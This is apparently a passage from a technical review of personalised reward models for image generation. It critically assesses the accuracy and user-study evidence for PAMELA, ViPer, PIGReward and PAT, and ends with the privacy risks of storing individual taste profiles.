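The predictor is a small network on top of larger ones that stay frozen. SigLIP2, an image-and-text network, encodes the picture and the prompt. A language model encodes two short descriptions, one of the user (age and gender, for example) and one of the picture's content, style and emotion. The system also learns an embedding for each user in the training data from their ratings. A small transformer combines these and outputs a predicted rating. Maerten and colleagues trained it on PAMELA, LAPIS and PARA together to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

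A new user has no learned embedding, so the system borrows from known users with similar ratings. The new user first rates about 15 images. With $v_i$ for SigLIP2's encoding of image $i$, the user's visual profile is

$$p_u = \frac{\sum_i r_{ui}\,v_i}{\sum_i r_{ui}}$$

which is an average of the images in which higher-rated ones count for more. The system finds the five known users with the most similar profiles and averages their embeddings $e_n$:

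$$\hat e_u = \sum_{n=1}^{5} w_n\,e_n, \qquad w_n \propto e^{\cos(p_u,\,p_n)/\tau}$$

The cosine measures how similar two profiles are, and $\tau$, set at 0.1, controls how strongly the weights favour the closest match. If there were only two neighbours, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, their weights would be 73% and 27%.

This profile is fairly crude, because an image the user dislikes still pulls the average towards itself, only less strongly than one they like. The profile therefore depends partly on which images the user saw, and two users with identical taste can get different profiles if they rated different images.

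### Accuracy for new users

The test used 27 people who were not in the training data. For two images rated by the same person, a prediction is correct if it puts the higher-rated image first. The other models in the table give each image the same score for everyone. The last column shows accuracy at predicting which image has the higher average rating.

| Accuracy (%) | Individual's ratings | Average ratings |
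|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| DeQA | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Q-Align (aesthetics version) | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| ImageReward | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| HPSv3 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| PAMELA | 66.3 | 68.0 |

These accuracies look low partly because a slider produces many near-ties. When the team excluded pairs whose ratings differed by less than about one step of the scale, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3 improved too, and the gap between them widened only slightly.

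PAMELA's lead over HPSv3 is 2 percentage points, and not all of it is evidence of personalisation. PAMELA was trained on ratings of images from the same two generators, collected in the same way as the test ratings, while the team used HPSv3 without further training. PAMELA's 66.3% accuracy is also the best of 11 combinations of settings that the team reports for the test set. That result used five neighbours and 15 example ratings per new user. With the same five neighbours, accuracy was 63.7% with 5 examples and 63.8% with 10, both slightly below HPSv3, and 65.1% with 20 or 25. If the borrowed embedding captured a new user's taste well, adding examples should not lower accuracy.

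A comparison with a version of the predictor trained without user embeddings gives a stronger reason for doubt. On all three datasets combined, the embedding raised accuracy for known users from 71.2% to 73.1% but lowered it for new users from 71.9% to 70.6%. Maerten and colleagues suggest that without the embedding, the model relies more on demographic information, which carries over better to new people. They kept the embedding because it helps known users, but on these figures, predictions for new users would be more accurate without a borrowed one.

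### Pairs on which people disagree

Because people often agree, a model can predict most individual choices from what people generally like. The team therefore tested PAMELA on image pairs that users had ranked in opposite orders. On these pairs it was right 61.4% of the time for known users and 55.2% for new ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. A predictor would have about the same accuracy if it always got 23% of the pairs right for known users, or 10% for new users, and guessed at random on the rest.

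Even 55.2% may overstate how well the predictor works for new users. A score that is the same for everybody gets exactly 50% only if equal numbers of people prefer each image. If three people prefer image A and two prefer image B, a shared score that puts A first is right 60% of the time. Maerten and colleagues don't report that the two sides were balanced, or how HPSv3 did on the same pairs. The result for known users is 6 points higher, so it is harder to explain in this way, and it fits the finding that learned embeddings help the people they came from. There is only weak evidence that PAMELA can predict which image a new user will prefer when people disagree.

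### Steering by rewriting the prompt

To make a picture for a user, the system asks a language model for 20 variations of their prompt that keep the content but are creative with lighting, composition, colour, mood and camera settings. FLUX.2 makes an image from each variation, and the predictor scores the images for that user. The system then gives the language model the best-scoring prompt and asks for 20 more. This loop runs up to five times, so one finished picture can require 100 images. It stops early if two rounds bring no improvement.

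One prompt asked for raw concrete walls with fiddle-leaf figs. For one user the loop moved the wall into a foggy "mystical forest", for another onto a city street seen from a low angle, and for a third into golden afternoon light. The forest and the street are new content, so the instruction to preserve the prompt's content didn't fully work. When the team repeated the process for each user, with the same starting noise but new suggestions from the language model, similar elements appeared again. This shows that the predictor steers each user's images in a consistent direction. It doesn't show that the direction matches the user's taste, because a predictor that was consistently wrong about someone would also give consistent results.

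PAMELA can also steer images towards photographic realism when the prompt asks for a stylised look. It did this with a prompt for giant mossy rocks floating above the clouds, "inspired by surrealist art". Maerten and colleagues take this as a sign that people systematically prefer realism, but about 61% of the images in PAMELA's dataset imitate photographs, which could also explain the shift. A user who wanted a painterly image would have to work against this default, much as they would with a pooled reward model.

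### Own taste and other people's taste

The user study covered 18 prompts and six target users. Participants saw two images for the same prompt and chose the one they preferred, without knowing how either was made. The candidates were the unaltered image, images steered with PAMELA for each of the six users, and images steered with HPSv3 or Q-Align using the same loop. The team calculated ratings on the Elo scale from 7,650 comparisons. The last column converts these ratings into win rates.

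| Image | Elo rating | Win rate against the unaltered image |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the participant | 1065 | 57% |
| PAMELA, for other users | 1038 | 53% |
| Unaltered | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

An image made for the participant's own taste beats one made for somebody else's by 27 points, a win rate of 54%. Personalisation therefore has a small effect, 4 percentage points above an even split. This is the cleanest measurement of that effect among the systems that learn from ratings or votes.

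Much of PAMELA's advantage remains when it uses another person's profile. Images made for the participant lead the unaltered ones by 49 points, and images made for other people lead them by 22, or 45% as much. PAMELA's lead over HPSv3 is 106 points, a win rate of 65%, and 79 of those points would remain with a stranger's profile. Most of its advantage over HPSv3 in this study therefore comes from making images that people in general like, or at least from damaging images less when steering them.

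All six target users were in the training data, so PAMELA had learned their embeddings from their own ratings. The study included no new users, who would probably gain less from personalization, given the results on disagreeing pairs. Six people are also too few to show how much the benefit varies between users. For its steering demonstrations, the team picked users whose ratings differed widely. If it picked these six the same way, the gap between a user's own profile and a typical stranger's would be smaller than 27 points.

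### Saturated colours and young raters

Maerten and colleagues also steered images for age groups by averaging the embeddings of the users in each group. Images for younger users were more saturated. From this they conclude that existing reward models have overfitted to dominant groups of annotators rather than capturing an average human taste.

Parts of this are plausible, because most of the 57 people behind HPS v2 were 35 or younger and reward models tend to favour saturated colours. But the experiment shows only what PAMELA predicts about age, so it doesn't establish what caused the bias in other models.

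PAMELA's own results are also evidence against a strong version of the claim. HPSv3 predicted the average ratings of PAMELA's images almost as well as PAMELA did (67.7% against 68.0%), which would be surprising if it had learned the taste of an unusual group. HPSv3's pictures became unpopular only once the loop searched for the highest scores. Over-optimisation would explain that even if the groups of raters had the same taste. Both causes may contribute, but the evidence for over-optimisation is stronger.

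### ViPer: asking people to explain

Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *ViPer*, asked people to comment on pictures in their own words, because a rating doesn't show what the person liked. Someone who likes cool colours but dislikes pixel art can easily write down both reactions to a piece of blue pixel art, but has no good way to express them in a single rating.

Users choose some images from a varied set of about 50 and say what they like or dislike about each. A vision-language model turns the comments into two lists of visual attributes, such as "muted colours" or "rough brushstrokes". The team trained it on 5,000 simulated people, for whom GPT-4 had written comments to match randomly assigned tastes. With $E$ for the generator's text encoder and $V_+$ and $V_-$ for the two lists, ViPer replaces the encoding of the prompt $p$ with

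$$E(p) + \beta\,\big[E(V_+) - E(V_-)\big]$$

It makes a similar correction to the noise estimate at every denoising step. The user sets $\beta$ with a slider, where 0 means no personalisation. Stable Diffusion does not need retraining. Raising $\beta$ fits the images more closely to the user's preferences, but makes images for the same prompt more alike.

Twenty people each commented on 8 to 20 images, then ranked sets of eight images for the same prompt by how much they liked them. When only one of the eight was personalised, they ranked it first 86.1% of the time. When the other seven had been personalised for other people, they ranked their own first 65.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. If the other seven were all equally appealing and the Bradley–Terry rule extended to groups of eight, that 65.4% would correspond to winning about 93% of two-way comparisons with an image personalised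 for someone else, compared with 54% for PAMELA.

The difference is too large to ignore, but ViPer's test was easier. One ViPer user liked dark, monochrome, surreal pictures and another liked bright, cheerful, realistic ones, so their images had little in common, whereas PAMELA mostly changed the light, camera angle and setting. Salehi and colleagues also tried to avoid users with similar preferences, and participants who had recently asked for gloomy surrealism could presumably tell which picture was theirs. Even so, the participants judged pictures for themselves, and the result suggests that a few written comments can convey more about taste than hundreds of ratings, at least for people with strong and contrasting preferences in art styles.

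Comments have limits too, since some people find it difficult to say why they like a picture. Dang and colleagues distrusted self-descriptions when they designed PPD. ViPer partly avoids this problem by having people react to actual pictures instead of describing their taste in the abstract. But Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, so it can miss some of a user's attributes.

### PIGReward: inferring the reasons

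PIGReward is designed to infer such reasons from a user's choices alone. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained two vision-language models. For each of a user's past choices, the first model writes an explanation of why the user might have preferred that image. The second uses these explanations to write criteria for that user, then scores two new images on each criterion and adds up the scores. The criteria might be realism and natural light for one user, and imagination and storytelling for another. Neither model has to be trained on the individual user.

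PIGReward was tested on PIGBench, for which 75 people each ranked between 5 and 15 sets of four images. It predicted 84.9% of their preferences, compared with 64.2% for GPT-4o given the same examples and 67.9% for the best reward model without information about the user. All the scores are multiples of 1/106, so the test probably involved only 50 to 100 comparisons. The lead is too big to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

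PIGBench also favours personalisation by design. A language model expanded each short prompt into four versions that differed in style and content, and the team removed sets that people seemed unlikely to disagree about. On ordinary Pick-a-Pic votes, PIGReward's accuracy was 63.8%. PickScore, which was trained on votes from that dataset, scored 51.0% in the same comparison but 70.5% in its own test. The two evaluations can't have used the same procedure, so the ranking of methods on Pick-a-Pic deserves little weight.

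Like PAMELA, PIGReward can steer prompt writing. The system trains a language model with DPO on pairs of prompts, using PIGReward to predict which prompt's image the user would prefer. The people who had supplied the PIGBench rankings preferred the resulting images to those from the original prompts and from a general-purpose prompt optimiser. A comparison with an optimiser trained for a different user would have been more informative.

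### PAT: fifty weights per person

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a person's taste to a short list of weights. Its method, PAT, resembles PIPE in predicting a user's reward with a weighted sum fitted to past votes, but it sums over the image's scores on several dimensions rather than over types of user. PAT does not change the generator.

In a preliminary experiment, the dimensions were existing measures: CLIP, the LAION aesthetics predictor, HPS v2, PickScore and a formula for colourfulness. For five artificial users with known weights, 100 votes were enough to predict about 90% of new choices, compared with about 80% for the best single measure. Despite these accurate predictions, the fitted weights could describe a user's taste badly. For one artificial user, the true weight for PickScore was 0.22 but the fitted weight was 0.44, probably because the measures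 overlap, so different weights can predict similar choices.

For real users, PAT learns its own dimensions. A vision-language model checked 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images for about 500 visual attributes from ViPer's list, and a network compressed each image's results into 50 numbers. A second network learned to score any image and prompt on 50 matching dimensions. Each user's weights are a shared average plus a personal deviation, with a penalty on large deviations. The weights of a user with few votes therefore stay close to the average, and they become more individual as votes accumulate.

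On 50 held-out votes from each of 631 users, PAT was correct about 77% of the time, compared with about 69.5% with one set of weights for everybody. That gain of 7 to 8 points is much larger than the 2 points by which PAMELA's embeddings help known users, although the data are different. The 631 users were Pick-a-Pic's heaviest voters, and most had more than 60 votes for training. Pick-a-Pic's app also kept each winner on screen, so the same picture often appears in several votes. Unless the team kept each prompt's votes together when it split the data into training and test sets, PAT could have been trained on many of the test images.

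PAT generates a picture by adjusting the starting noise in 30 small steps to raise the user's reward, much as ReNO did in Abdel Magid and colleagues' audit. GPT-5.5 then judged which of two images suited the user better, based on a profile it had written from ten of the user's votes. It chose PAT's image over one from untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 63.0% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues' reproduction of PPD won 58.5%, far below the 78% that Dang and colleagues reported for new users with a different generator and judge. Images made by adding a written profile to the prompt won 55.7%.

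PAT also tested whether its images were better in general. They won between 45.4% and 52.0% of comparisons with the untuned generator's images when scored by PickScore, HPS, CLIP and the aesthetics predictor. The judge was also told to ignore technical quality. General improvement therefore probably doesn't explain the 63.0%, though it accounts for much of PAMELA's gain. However, the judge's profile included favourite subjects as well as style, and the users themselves never saw the images. PAT therefore has only indirect evidence that users would like its images, though it has good evidence that it can predict their votes.

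### Demographics and private taste

PAMELA's results suggest that inferring taste from age, gender or nationality wouldn't work very well, though it would spare new users from rating anything. Removing demographic information from the full model lowered accuracy for new users from 70.6% to 70.3% and raised it slightly for known users.

Some research relies on such inferences anyway, because real users' histories are private. Abdal, Burgess and colleagues, in *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, built a benchmark of about 10,000 invented people. A language model gave each one a demographic backstory, derived typical clothing, lighting and settings from it, and wrote descriptions of 30 pictures the person might post. Their system personalises a new prompt by retrieving suitable details from these descriptions. It succeeds if a judge can't tell the result from something the person might share.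 The standard of success is a language model's idea of what somebody with that background would like, so a system could do well by reproducing stereotypes.

Profiles of real people raise the opposite problem, because they can be revealing. Bai and colleagues warn that both voting histories and the fitted weights may expose sensitive information, and they call for services to protect them. In one of ViPer's published examples, a participant's list of likes includes "Queer Art" next to gothic and melancholy themes. Salehi and colleagues mention serving such preferences as a benefit of the method, since some participants wanted pictures that a standard generator rarely makes, such as people who don't conform to gender roles. In some places, the same list could endanger the person it describes. A list of 50 weights is harder to read than a list of words, but anyone with access to the scoring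 network could use the weights to find out which pictures the person prefers.
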